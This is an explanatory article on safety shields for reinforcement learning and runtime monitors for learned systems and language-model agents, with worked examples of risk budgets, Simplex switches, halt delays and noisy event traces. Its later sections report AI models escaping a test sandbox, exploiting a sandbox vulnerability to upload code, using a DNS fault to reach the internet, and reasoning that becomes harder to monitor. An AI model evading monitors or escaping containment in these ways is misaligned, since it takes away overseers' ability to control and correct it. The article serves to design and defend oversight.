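The absolute shield treats 2A and 4A as equally dangerous, which is hard to justify once the wind's probability is known. If the wind diverts 5% of all moves, a drone that flies north from 4C crashes with probability 5%. A crash from 3B requires two gusts in a row (0.25%), and a crash from 2A requires three (0.0125%). In 4A, the lowest achievable crash risk is about 14%.

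A *probabilistic shield* uses these numbers. Let *r*(*s*, *h*) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within *h* steps from state *s*. It is 1 if *s* is unsafe. For a safe state it is 0 when *h* = 0, and otherwise

*r*(*s*, *h*) = min over actions *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *r*(*s*′, *h* − 1),

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s*′. The risk of one particular action is the same sum without the minimum. The shield permits the action if this risk is at most a threshold ε. Computing all the values takes time linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon *h*.

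With ε = 5% and a horizon of 20 steps, the shield permits flying east from 1A, where the risk is about 0.01%, and blocks flying east from 3A, where it is about 14%. If the drone is already in 4A, no action meets the threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lets the shield fall back on the action with the lowest risk, which is flying north. Another option is a fixed emergency action such as braking or landing.

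The horizon has to be finite in many applications. If something can go wrong with a tiny probability at every step, it will go wrong eventually, and a shield with an infinite horizon would reject every action. But a shield with a finite horizon can't account for dangers beyond it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) tested a shield with a ten-step horizon in Pac-Man. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and in the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield. Several ghosts can encircle the player, and ten steps were not enough to avoid that.

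The shield used a relative threshold. It permitted an action if δ times its risk was no greater than the lowest risk available in that state. With δ = 0.5, for instance, an action could be up to twice as risky as the safest one. This rule always permits at least one action, but it sets no fixed limit on risk.

### How permitted risks add up

The risk of an action, as defined above, assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, but nothing forces it to. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows the consequence with a four-step example. At each step the agent can take action A, which is harmless, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 10%. The probability of reaching a bad state within the four steps should stay at or below 10%, which the agent can satisfy by taking B at most once.

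At the first step, the shield permits B, because an agent that takes B now and A from then on has a total risk of exactly 10%. If all goes well, the same calculation at the second step gives the same result, since the shield keeps no record of the risk already taken. It permits B four times in a row. The probability of harm is then

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.3439,

or about 34%, more than three times the intended limit. With 20 such steps it would be 88%. So ε limits the risk that each decision makes unavoidable, and someone who reads it as a limit for the whole mission can be badly wrong.

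The review accepts this weakness deliberately. One alternative is to forbid B altogether, which is safe here but in other models can leave the agent with no action, even though safe policies exist. Another is to permit B only if the agent has not taken it before. The review objects that such *permissive policies* are hard to compute and restrict the agent because of past risks that did no harm. That objection has some force if only the present risk matters, but not if an operator has promised a regulator a 10% limit per mission.

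*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) enforces the overall limit by giving each step its own threshold and keeping the sum of the thresholds within that limit. It proves that the agent then respects the overall limit, provided that a backup policy trained only for safety does so from the start. The simplest choice is to divide the limit equally among the steps, which would give each step 2.5% in the example. Action B would then never be allowed, although taking it once is within the overall limit.

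*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids this waste by attaching a risk budget to each state. When the agent acts, it also assigns a budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current budget, and each budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state. A bad state therefore always gets a budget of 1. If the agent starts with a budget of 0.1 and takes B, the bad outcome, which has probability 0.1, uses up 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The good outcome then gets a budget of 0, and only A remains available. If the agent takes A first, the budget stays at 0.1 and B is still possible later. The agent can therefore take B once, at any step.

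Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their budget method keeps the total risk within the limit both during and after training. They also note that the shield of Jansen and colleagues can violate safety in practice. Jansen and colleagues had warned that a sequence of bad choices might lead to such a violation. The budget method requires known probabilities for everything relevant to safety. *ProSh* (2025) extends the idea to environments without a known model, but its budget limits an expected cost, and the budget conditions hold only approximately.

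### Two experiments with drones

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports two experiments in simulated grid worlds. Both use pre-shields and a version of proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm, that accepts lists of forbidden actions.

In one experiment, the agent controls a drone that delivers packages while a second drone moves around the same area. The shield gives an absolute guarantee against collisions and assumes that the second drone is trying to cause one. The agent receives a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions, and its reward, averaged over five runs, was about as high as the shielded agent's. The shielded agent never collided and reached that reward in a fraction of the time, because the shield handled the hard part of the task, which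 was avoiding the other drone.

The other experiment has a single drone, which the wind displaces with a probability of 5% in each cell. The researchers trained one agent without a shield and three with shields that looked 20 steps ahead, with thresholds of 0%, 3% and 5%.

| Shield | Path learned |
|---|---|
| None | Shortest path, through a narrow gap between buildings |
| ε = 5% or 3% | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls |
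| ε = 0% | All the way around the building |

Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. The agents with thresholds of 3% and 5% also learned faster and collected more reward than both the unshielded agent and the zero-risk agent, which lost part of its reward by taking the long detour.

A shield therefore need not slow learning, and tolerating a little risk can help. But the researchers knew the layout of these worlds and the strength of the wind, so the experiments don't show how a shield performs when its model is wrong.

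### When the model is wrong

The main objection to shielding is that the guarantee covers only what the model describes, and a file agent's model may leave out Windows junctions. The review acknowledges this and adds that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly, which requires separate methods.

In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the game counts as won for the agent when the environment does something that the model excludes. For example, if the model limits inflow to the tank to two litres per second and a broken valve lets in five, the shield has no further obligations. However, the discrepancy is visible in the shield's input, so engineers can attach an alarm to it.

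Alshiekh and colleagues reply that some model of the environment is unavoidable, because if the safety of an action depends on the environment's state, nobody can tell safe actions from unsafe ones without knowing something about it. The model can be crude. Their model of the tank contains only ranges for the inflow and outflow, and leaves out the energy consumption that the agent is learning to reduce.

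This answers the objection that shields require more knowledge than other ways of blocking actions, but it does not show that the knowledge is available in a given case. Engineers can measure the wind around a building, but they have no comparable description of everything a computer command might do. Using a more cautious model of the environment helps only up to a point, because each additional behavior the model allows for shrinks the winning region. When no safe action remains, the review recommends lowering the safety requirement.

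A shield can also learn its model from data. Goodall and Belardinelli describe three versions of their method that need less and less prior knowledge. The first uses exact probabilities, and its guarantee holds from the start of training. The second estimates the probabilities from experience, so its guarantee is statistical. The third estimates the risk of each action without a model, and they prove only that it converges. An agent that still has to learn which actions are dangerous will sometimes take them during training.

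### Computing cost and current tools

A computation that is linear in the number of states is still slow when that number is huge, and each additional moving object multiplies it. The main remedy is to leave out everything irrelevant to safety. In Pac-Man, eating a dot doesn't change how dangerous the ghosts are, so Jansen and colleagues ignored the dots, which reduced a model of about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². They then computed the shield one ghost at a time and considered only positions within the ten-step horizon. The largest maze still took almost six hours on a single processor core in 2018.

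The computation happens once, before training, and the results go into a table. At runtime the shield only looks up the current state, so the agent doesn't have to wait for the computation.

For years, a lack of convenient software limited the use of shields. Pranger and Könighofer know of only one tool that computes shields for probabilistic environments, their own Tempest, and until recently its users had to write the code that connected it to a learning program. In June 2026 they presented TempestPy, which provides this connection in Python, the language used for most reinforcement learning. A user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold, then wraps the environment in a pre-shield or post-shield with a few lines of code. The user normally also has to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model, and an error in that function makes the shield look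 up the wrong row of the table.

A companion library, MiniGridSafe, generates the model automatically for a family of grid worlds. In one, the agent crosses slippery tiles next to lava. The unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but fell into the lava throughout training. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% reduced the falls to a small number. In another, an adversary patrols the grid. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it, but the agent with a zero-risk shield soon reached the goal reliably.

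Outside such grids, people still have to build the model themselves, which takes considerable effort and expertise. Tempest also stores every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to represent large sets of states symbolically and to generate models automatically for robot simulators.

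## How is a monitor attached to a learned system in production?

A monitor or shield needs events, so engineers have to decide where in the running system to read them. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues distinguish an event from the process that detects and reports it. In one of their examples, the event is only a name, *temperatureLimit*, and it occurs when a sensor measures 20°C or more. They treat choosing events as part of writing the specification, because a rule can refer only to what the events record.

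A change in how events are recorded can make a system appear to violate a rule when it hasn't. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a rule that a green light should be followed by a red one. A trace seems to violate this rule if it records the green light twice in a row, or if a pedestrian presses a button between the green and red lights. Similarly, a monitor for the single-use file rule raises a false alarm if the log records each deletion both when the agent requests it and when it is complete, because one approved deletion then looks like two.

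### Where the events come from

A runtime monitor can check signals from a system's sensors. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes a 2022 experiment with R2U2, a NASA monitor for aircraft and other physical systems. A neural network guides a simulated aircraft along the centre line of a runway. It uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading error, and a simple controller steers accordingly. R2U2 filters signals from the aircraft and the network and turns them into propositions such as "the heading error exceeds 10°". When a proposition is based on a direct measurement, its accuracy depends on the sensor and the threshold, and engineers can test both. But no threshold on pixel values can determine whether a runway is in view, so that proposition requires another neural network, which makes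 errors of its own. If both networks use the same camera, dirt on the lens can mislead both, so He and colleagues also allow for data from independent sources, such as redundant sensors and pilot input.

*Predicted classes and values.* The labeller does almost nothing here because the network's output is already the label. One R2U2 rule requires the estimated distance from the centre line to stay below a fixed limit. This catches absurd outputs but not plausible mistakes. For example, a network that keeps reporting a distance of zero while the aircraft drifts towards the grass satisfies the rule. Rules over time help a little because they can ignore a brief dropout, which the controller corrects anyway, and raise an alarm when there are too many bad outputs per minute.

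Some monitors read a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. The labeller is usually a small classifier trained on examples to recognise a pattern in these numbers. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company runs such classifiers on every token (a word or piece of a word) that its monitored models generate. Such a classifier needs little enough computation to check everything, and it can react before the model has acted. It outputs only a score, though, and OpenAI treats a high score as a reason to look more closely, using automated reviewers that are slower and need more computation. Other activation monitors instead look for inputs unlike the training data.

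*Proposed actions and tool calls.* A program between the agent and its tools can read the name and arguments of each call exactly, but the call's effect is less certain. A call to *delete* with a file path is easy to label, but a command that runs a script may do anything the script contains. A service that looks harmless can also be used in unexpected ways. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, they had written files to an internal service for software packages and used it as a message board between agents that were supposed to have no contact. A labeller that treated the service only as a store of packages would have had no label for a message.

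Some facts a monitor needs, such as whether a user gave permission, may appear only in a conversation. A second language model usually labels this free text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that such monitors now commonly review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its written reasoning, or both. Reasoning can reveal an intention that no single action shows, but only if the model writes it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), which draws on the institute's tests of models before release, says that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable.

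For the file rule, therefore, an engineer can read *delete* from the agent's tool calls but should read *approve* from a record that the agent cannot write to, such as the database behind an approval button.

### A gate or a log

A gate holds each action until the monitor approves it, so it can prevent the first violation. A log monitor cannot, because it reads a record of actions while the agent continues to act.

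OpenAI describes the usual gate for AI assistants as one that blocks disallowed actions and asks the user to approve sensitive ones. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's staff must by default run the company's coding agent, Codex, with a gate of this type called Auto-Review, which judges potentially risky operations and sends them back to the user.

Gates add delay, nearly all of it from the labeller, since the monitor itself takes only microseconds. A labeller that looks up a tool's name is also fast, but one that uses a language model to predict what a script will do may take seconds. If an agent makes a call every two seconds without a gate, and the labeller takes three seconds to label each one, every call takes five seconds and the whole run takes two and a half times as long.

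A log monitor can work slowly without delaying the agent, and it can examine a long stretch of activity together. OpenAI argues that this longer view matters more as models work alone for hours or days, because checks on individual actions no longer show what the whole run is leading to. In one of its cases, earlier models had given up on uploading code to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. A later model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and used the vulnerability to upload the code.

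This is a good argument against gates that keep no record of earlier actions, but the monitor for the file rule stores earlier approvals in its state. Such a monitor cannot recognise a dangerous sequence that nobody described in advance, though a language model that reads the log might. Present systems of both kinds are still limited on long sequences. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, concludes that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

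Combining a gate with a log monitor makes sense for many agents. Deletions, payments and messages to outsiders go through the gate because nobody can undo them, and the log monitor covers everything else. The log monitor then needs a way to stop the agent.

### If the monitor fails

Monitors crash, lose their network connection and run out of memory like other programs. A system *fails closed* if it stops acting when its monitor stops, and *fails open* if it continues.

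A log monitor fails open by default. The agent doesn't wait for it, so a monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report. One remedy is to give the agent a short-lived permission that only a working monitor can renew.

OpenAI has built a large system that fails closed. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every job in the company's research infrastructure that runs a model, and can stop any of them. The stopping mechanism works as follows, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report:

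1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model at work. Depending on the risk, it raises an alarm or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. When the job next asks for model output, the program that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the program refuses.

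If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the program refuses every such request until the service is back. All of OpenAI's research jobs with frontier models, its most capable ones, work this way. Because the check takes place where the model runs, it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to build a stop function into an experiment.

Because Control Room fails closed, one fault in it can halt all of OpenAI's frontier research, and people who lose days of work to a faulty monitor will want to switch it off. OpenAI also applies the fail-closed principle to human decisions. Under the procedure it published in August 2026, the most serious alarms go to the safety, security and research teams at once. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

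### The Simplex architecture

Refusing every request is no option for an aircraft in motion. When its monitor raises an alarm or breaks down, something else has to steer. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, provides a substitute. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. At each decision:

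1. Both controllers read the current state and propose a command.
2. The switch calculates which states the system could reach under the complex controller before a later decision could take effect.
3. If the simple controller could keep the system safe from every one of those states, the complex controller's command goes through.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.
5. When the system is well away from danger again, the switch may return control to the complex controller.

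Let *R* be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on, and let τ be the longest time until a later switch could take effect. In state *s*, the switch must fire if

some state that the system can reach from *s* within time τ lies outside *R*.

If the system starts in *R* and the switch obeys this condition, it is still in *R* at every later decision, so the simple controller can always take over. The proof does not depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands, so that controller can be a neural network.

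A car approaching a wall shows how much τ matters. Say it moves at speed *v*, the complex controller can accelerate by at most *a*, and the simple controller brakes with deceleration *b*. In the worst case the car accelerates throughout τ and only then begins to brake. The switch must therefore fire as soon as the distance to the wall is no greater than

*v*τ + *a*τ²/2 + (*v* + *a*τ)²/(2*b*).

With *v* = 10 m/s, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b* = 5 m/s², the braking distance alone is 10 metres. R2U2 typically updates its verdicts once or ten times per second. The switch must fire at about 11.4 metres if τ is 0.1 seconds and at 25.4 metres if τ is one second, so a slow monitor takes control from the better controller much earlier.

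The set *R* serves the same purpose as a shield's winning region, but it can be smaller because it includes only states from which one particular controller can keep the system safe. Simplex may therefore intervene where a shield would not. However, engineers need to analyse only the simple controller, which may be a few lines of code.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. The US Air Force has used a related system called Auto GCAS on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in the role of the complex controller. Auto GCAS predicts whether an automatic climb would still clear the terrain and takes over from the pilot when hardly any margin is left.

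The design for learned components by He and colleagues is based on ASTM F3269, an industry standard for run-time assurance. The network's estimates pass through a switch before reaching the aircraft's controller, and the R2U2 monitor runs alongside. When R2U2 detects a violation of an important rule, the switch can change to a fallback, such as dead reckoning, which estimates the position from speed and direction, or a procedure that stops the aircraft and contacts a remote operator.

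The rules are formulas of temporal logic with time limits. One of them is meant to raise an alarm if a large heading error lasts longer than ten seconds. The printed version is

G((|*he*| > 10°) U[0 s, 9 s] (|*he*| ≤ 8°)),

where *he* is the heading error and the brackets give the time within which the second condition must come true. With the usual meaning of "until", this formula is stricter than its description. At a heading error of 9°, neither condition holds, so the rule is violated at once. The version

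G(|*he*| > 10° → F[0 s, 9 s] |*he*| ≤ 8°)

is closer to the intention: whenever the error exceeds 10°, it must fall to 8° or less within nine seconds. The slip is easy to make, and a correct monitor generated from the wrong formula would raise false alarms.

Neither version is a Simplex condition, because neither includes the aircraft's position. An aircraft rolling at an assumed 5 metres per second with a heading error of 10° moves almost 9 metres sideways in ten seconds. This may be harmless near the centre line, but near the edge of the runway the alarm would come too late. The monitor also needs a position limit that leaves the fallback enough time to act.

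To find such limits, He and colleagues used SYSAI, a statistical tool that ran the simulation from many starting positions and headings. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centre line. About half stayed within 40 feet, and runs that began to the left of the line did much better than those that began to the right. A tight limit would therefore switch the network off in nearly every run, while a loose one would let the aircraft leave the runway. The resulting boundary is estimated from simulated runs, but the Simplex guarantee requires a proven set *R*. The network had also learned from images produced by the same flight simulator. He and colleagues present the architecture as a first step and leave a version suitable for certification to later work.

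### How much happens before a halt

Halting a language-model agent also involves a delay τ. According to OpenAI, Control Room stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay arises because the program that runs the models caches recent permissions for a short time, so a job told to stop can continue until its cached permission expires. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

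An agent that makes one call every two seconds can use those 35 seconds for

35 ÷ 2 = 17.5,

or about 17 more complete calls. For an agent that edits documents, this may be tolerable, but at PocketOS a single call did the damage. Refusing further output also does not, by itself, end a command that is already running on some other machine.

Jobs with many agents can make many more calls before a halt takes effect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company combines halts and monitoring with sandboxes, alignment training and safeguards that block dangerous requests. It supports strict controls during research partly because some jobs are very large, such as one in which a team of 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent made a call every two seconds, the team could complete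 about 170,000 calls before a halt took effect.

The halt is usually the shortest part of the delay. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a fault in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 gives the times from OpenAI's account. The table's last column shows how many calls an agent could make in each interval at one call every two seconds.

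| Interval | Length | Possible calls |
|---|---|---|
| From the behaviour to its detection | up to 15 minutes | 450 |
| From detection to the start of human review | 3 minutes | 90 |
| From there to the halt of the job | about 2.5 hours | 4,500 |
| Maximum delay of Control Room, for comparison | 35 seconds | 17 |

People took up most of the time here. OpenAI now halts a research job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the long third interval for that event. For less clear-cut events, its August procedure allows up to 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 for people to decide, enough for 1,800 calls, whereas eliminating the cache delay would save only 17.

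Faster detection takes more computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce output. Wider coverage also takes more, but a fast halt only helps on runs that are monitored. Before the breakout in July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the uses it thought most dangerous and did not monitor every run with tools. It has since extended monitoring to all output from frontier models in research.

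### Why a model update can invalidate a labeller's error rates

Engineers measure a labeller's error rate on examples, and the figure holds only as long as the system keeps producing similar ones. Suppose a labeller misses 5% of deletions that an agent makes through a tool called *delete* and 60% of those hidden in scripts. The current model uses scripts for a tenth of its deletions, so the labeller misses

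0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%

of them overall. A new model likes scripts better and uses them for half of its deletions. The labeller now misses 32.5%, although nobody has changed a line of it. How such errors add up over a long trace is a separate calculation, and it starts from rates like these.

Activation classifiers are even more sensitive to model updates because they depend on what particular internal values represent in one network, and retraining can change that. After an update, engineers have to test the classifiers again and may have to train new ones.

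Some evidence suggests that when a monitor reads a model's reasoning, an old error rate is more likely to be too low than too high. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two warning signs: how well a model can reason without writing its reasoning down, and how well it can control what the written reasoning shows. Better pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, improved the first ability, as did some changes to the network's design. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. The researchers call both measures imperfect, and neither is the error rate of an actual labeller, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

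Similarly, SYSAI's limits for the taxiing aircraft apply to one network paired with one controller, and a retrained network could drift in different places.

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several checks on OpenAI's monitoring: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitors. Recorded incidents come from older models, so after an update a labeller can score well on them and still miss what the new model does. Audits of current traffic measure how well the labeller handles the new model, but they can begin only once people are using it. Before a model leaves the sandbox for use by staff, OpenAI therefore also replays records of earlier work with Codex and examines how the new model behaves.

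### Which systems use temporal rules

R2U2 is the clearest example of a monitor with formal temporal rules attached to a neural network, but the taxiing experiment ran only in a simulator. Products and company systems for language-model agents work differently.

LlamaFirewall, which Meta open-sourced in 2025, combines a classifier for malicious instructions, a language model that checks whether an agent's reasoning still serves the user's goal, and a program that searches generated code for security flaws. Amazon's AgentCore, a commercial platform for running agents, can check each tool call at a gateway against permissions written in Cedar, an access-control language. OpenAI's internal monitoring starts with activation classifiers, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people.

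| System | What it reads | What decides | Formal temporal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2U2 in the taxiing experiment | Aircraft signals, network outputs | Temporal-logic formulas | Yes |
| Auto GCAS | Flight data, terrain map | Predicted flight path | No |
| LlamaFirewall | Prompts, reasoning, code | Classifier, language model, code checker | No |
| AgentCore's gateway | Tool calls | Permission rule for each call | No |
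| Auto-Review | Risky operations by Codex | Judgement on each operation | No |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring | Activations, tool calls, reasoning | Classifiers, language models, people | No |

The gap between a permission rule and a temporal rule is smaller than the table suggests. A Cedar rule judges one request and has no memory of earlier ones, so on its own it cannot express the file rule. But if another program stores whether an approval has occurred and attaches that fact to each request, the permission rule can demand it. The stored bit is then the state of the monitor from the file rule, except that a programmer maintains it by hand. (Research systems for agents generate such state from formulas.)

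OpenAI's automatic halt is also close to a formal rule. "No research job ever reaches the internet" is a safety property of the simplest type, because a monitor can check it without remembering earlier events. Most of what the company looks for is harder to express. Its reviewers search for data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, and no formula over tool names defines these, so a classifier or language model has to label them.

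A temporal rule could still govern what happens after the label. With the interval operator of Havelund and Roşu, the formula

G(*call* → ¬[*alert*, *clear*))

forbids tool calls from the moment of an alert until a person clears it. A gate could enforce this with one bit of memory, and the 30 minutes that OpenAI's teams have for their decision would no longer give the agent time to act. The price is that every false alarm would stop the work until somebody had looked at it.

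## What can a monitor conclude when events are missing or mislabelled?

The three-valued monitor allows for an unknown future but assumes its record of the past is exact. If a labeller misses an approval, the trace omits it, and a verdict that should be final can be wrong. A sound verdict also has to account for possible errors in the trace.

Bollig therefore defines the verdict in terms of compatible executions, those that would have produced exactly what the monitor received. The verdict is *violated* if every compatible execution violates the rule, *satisfied* if every one satisfies it, and *undecided* otherwise.

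Suppose a monitor for the file rule reads only tool calls, so an approval appears as *other*. After *other, delete*, the verdict is undecided because the first event may have been an approval. The verdict is "violated" only if the first event is a deletion.

Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that a standard LTL monitor treats a missing proposition as false. In their simulation, a rover inspecting a nuclear facility must not return to base unless it detects gamma radiation. If the rover returns and the trace contains no radiation reading, the standard monitor reports a violation, although the sensor may have failed. Ferrando and Malvone replace each proposition with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false". When neither is present, the original proposition's truth value is unknown.

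### Faults that nobody can see

A monitor can detect some events only through their consequences, because the events never appear in the observations. Bollig illustrates this with four small systems. Each emits the signal *p* at every step as long as no fault has occurred, and a fault may occur once. The observer sees the signals *p* and *r* but not the fault.

| System | What happens when the fault occurs | Can the observer infer the fault? |
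|---|---|---|
| S1 | *p* continues for one more step, then *r* forever | Yes, two steps later |
| S2 | *p* continues forever | Never |
| S3 | *p* is absent for that one step, then continues forever | Yes, at once |
| S4 | *p* continues for any number of steps, then *r* forever | Yes, but with no limit on the delay |

A fault is *diagnosable* if the observer can eventually infer it whenever it occurs. This holds for S1, S3 and S4, but only S1 and S3 have a fixed limit on the delay. A Simplex switch needs such a limit, so eventual inference in S4 would be of little use.

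S3 depends on the observer registering steps in which it sees nothing. If the log leaves out these empty steps, S3 looks exactly like S2.

All these inferences also require a model of the system. In S1, the monitor can infer a fault from *r* because the model contains no other way to produce *r*. If any event may follow any other, as classical runtime verification assumes, the monitor cannot prove from any observation that a hidden fault occurred.

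### Four kinds of noise

Other errors affect events that the monitor should have received correctly. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) defines four kinds of noise, each a single change to the trace on its way to the monitor. The table shows how they can affect monitoring of the file rule.

| Noise | Change | Sent | Received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
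| Loss | One event disappears | *approve, delete* | *delete* | False alarm |
| Loss | One event disappears | *other, delete* | *other* | Missed violation |
| Corruption | One event turns into another | *other, other* | *other, delete* | False alarm |
| Reordering | Two neighbouring events swap places | *delete, approve* | *approve, delete* | Missed violation |
| Repetition | One event appears twice | *approve, delete* | *approve, delete, delete* | Correct verdict |

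A labelling mistake is a corruption, but events can be reordered without any fault, for instance when a program merges logs from two machines whose clocks disagree. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) stresses that a channel that only reorders events can change verdicts even when nothing fails.

In *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister call a rule *immune* to a kind of noise if that noise never changes the verdict. The file rule is immune to repetition, because a second copy of an approval or a deletion makes no difference. The earlier example of a log that records each deletion twice shows that the single-use rule is not immune to repetition.

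A complete ban on deletions, G ¬*delete*, is immune to repetition and reordering but not to loss, because the lost event may be the deletion. Even when events can be lost, a deletion that arrives must have happened, so every alarm is correct. Kauffman and colleagues call such a verdict *trustworthy*. An operator can act on these alarms without hesitation, but the absence of an alarm does little to show that nothing was deleted.

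Kauffman and colleagues also show that a rule immune to one change is immune to any number of them. If removing one event never changes the verdict, removing a second event from the shortened trace doesn't change it either, and so on.

No useful rule is immune to corruption, in which events are mislabelled. Repeated corruption can turn any trace into any other trace of the same length, so the monitor of an immune rule would have to give the same verdict on all traces of that length. If that verdict is ever "violated", no trace can satisfy the rule, and if it is ever "satisfied", no trace can break it. Otherwise, the monitor stays undecided forever. This makes labelling mistakes harder to deal with than lost or reordered messages.

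The damage from a lost event depends on the rule and the run. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* distinguishes irreplaceable events from interchangeable ones. Suppose each event disappears independently with probability 1%. If a person approves deletions five times before the first deletion, the file rule's monitor raises a false alarm only if all five approvals disappear, which has a probability of one in ten billion. With a single approval, the probability is 1%.

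### What EDMon adds

Ferguson and colleagues' logic, EDMon, extends LTL with operators for noise, for further observations, and for what the events sent so far already determine. They use it to state and prove results about immunity and trustworthiness in one formal language. They also correct some earlier claims, including Kauffman and colleagues' theorem about combinations of noise, which is false as printed. The corrected theorem implies that loss, corruption and repetition together can turn any non-empty trace into any other, so a monitor can never be certain of anything unless the noise is limited in some way.

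EDMon also helps find a better condition to monitor. If a rule is about the trace the system sent, the best condition to check is that every trace that could have produced the received one breaks the rule. Existing tools such as R2U2 cannot check this condition directly, but for some rules it reduces to an ordinary LTL formula.

Counting rules are the worked case. Suppose an agent may delete at most three files, and at most two labels in the whole run are wrong. Four deletion labels do not prove four deletions, because two of the labels may be mistakes, but six labels do. The monitor should therefore raise its alarm at the sixth label. In general, if at most *l* labels are wrong,

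*k* + *l* received events guarantee *k* real ones,

and Ferguson and colleagues prove that no weaker condition would be safe.

Two imperfect logs can also support conclusions together that neither supports alone. Suppose one log may have swapped two neighbouring events, another may have at most one wrong label, and both show *approve, delete, other*. The approval must have come before the deletion, because if the first log had swapped them, the second would have two wrong labels. The third event remains uncertain, because the first log may have swapped it with the next event.

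The weak point is the limit on the number of errors. A labeller with a 1% error rate averages two mistakes in 200 steps, but if the mistakes are independent, it makes more than two in about a third of such runs. Ferguson and colleagues also leave the general method for turning EDMon conditions into LTL formulas to a later paper.

### Sets of possible traces

A program can apply Bollig's definition by keeping track of every state that the rule's monitor might be in. The single-use rule has the states Closed, Open and Broken. Suppose that part of the log is missing and two deletions follow:

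| Event | Possible states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Closed | undecided |
| Gap in the log | Closed, Open, Broken | undecided |
| *delete* | Closed, Broken | undecided |
| *delete* | Broken | violated |

Whatever happened during the gap, at most one unused approval remained afterwards, and one approval cannot cover two deletions. It is therefore certain that at least one deletion was unapproved, even if the missing events are never recovered.

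This only works if the monitor can tell when events are missing. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) has each component number its messages, so the monitor can tell whether any are missing from a given interval. Without the numbers, the monitor could never report a violation, because an approval might have been lost before any given deletion.

Stated assumptions narrow the set of possible traces further. If the database behind the approval button shows no approval during the gap, the monitor can rule out the state Open, and the first deletion is enough to prove a violation.

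*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for rules with deadlines. In its main example, the rule requires an event *a* within the first 10 time units and forbids an event *b*, which the monitor cannot see, during the first 20. For instance, *a* could be a program renewing its lock on a folder, and *b* could be another program writing to that folder.

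The assumption is that *b* never happens in the first time unit or within ten units after an *a*. The monitor detects one *a* at time 0, a second between times 6 and 7, and a third between times 15 and 16. The first *a* rules out *b* until time 10, the second until at least 16, and the third until at least 25. By time 16, the monitor can therefore output "satisfied", although it never detects *b* and doesn't have exact times for two of the three events.

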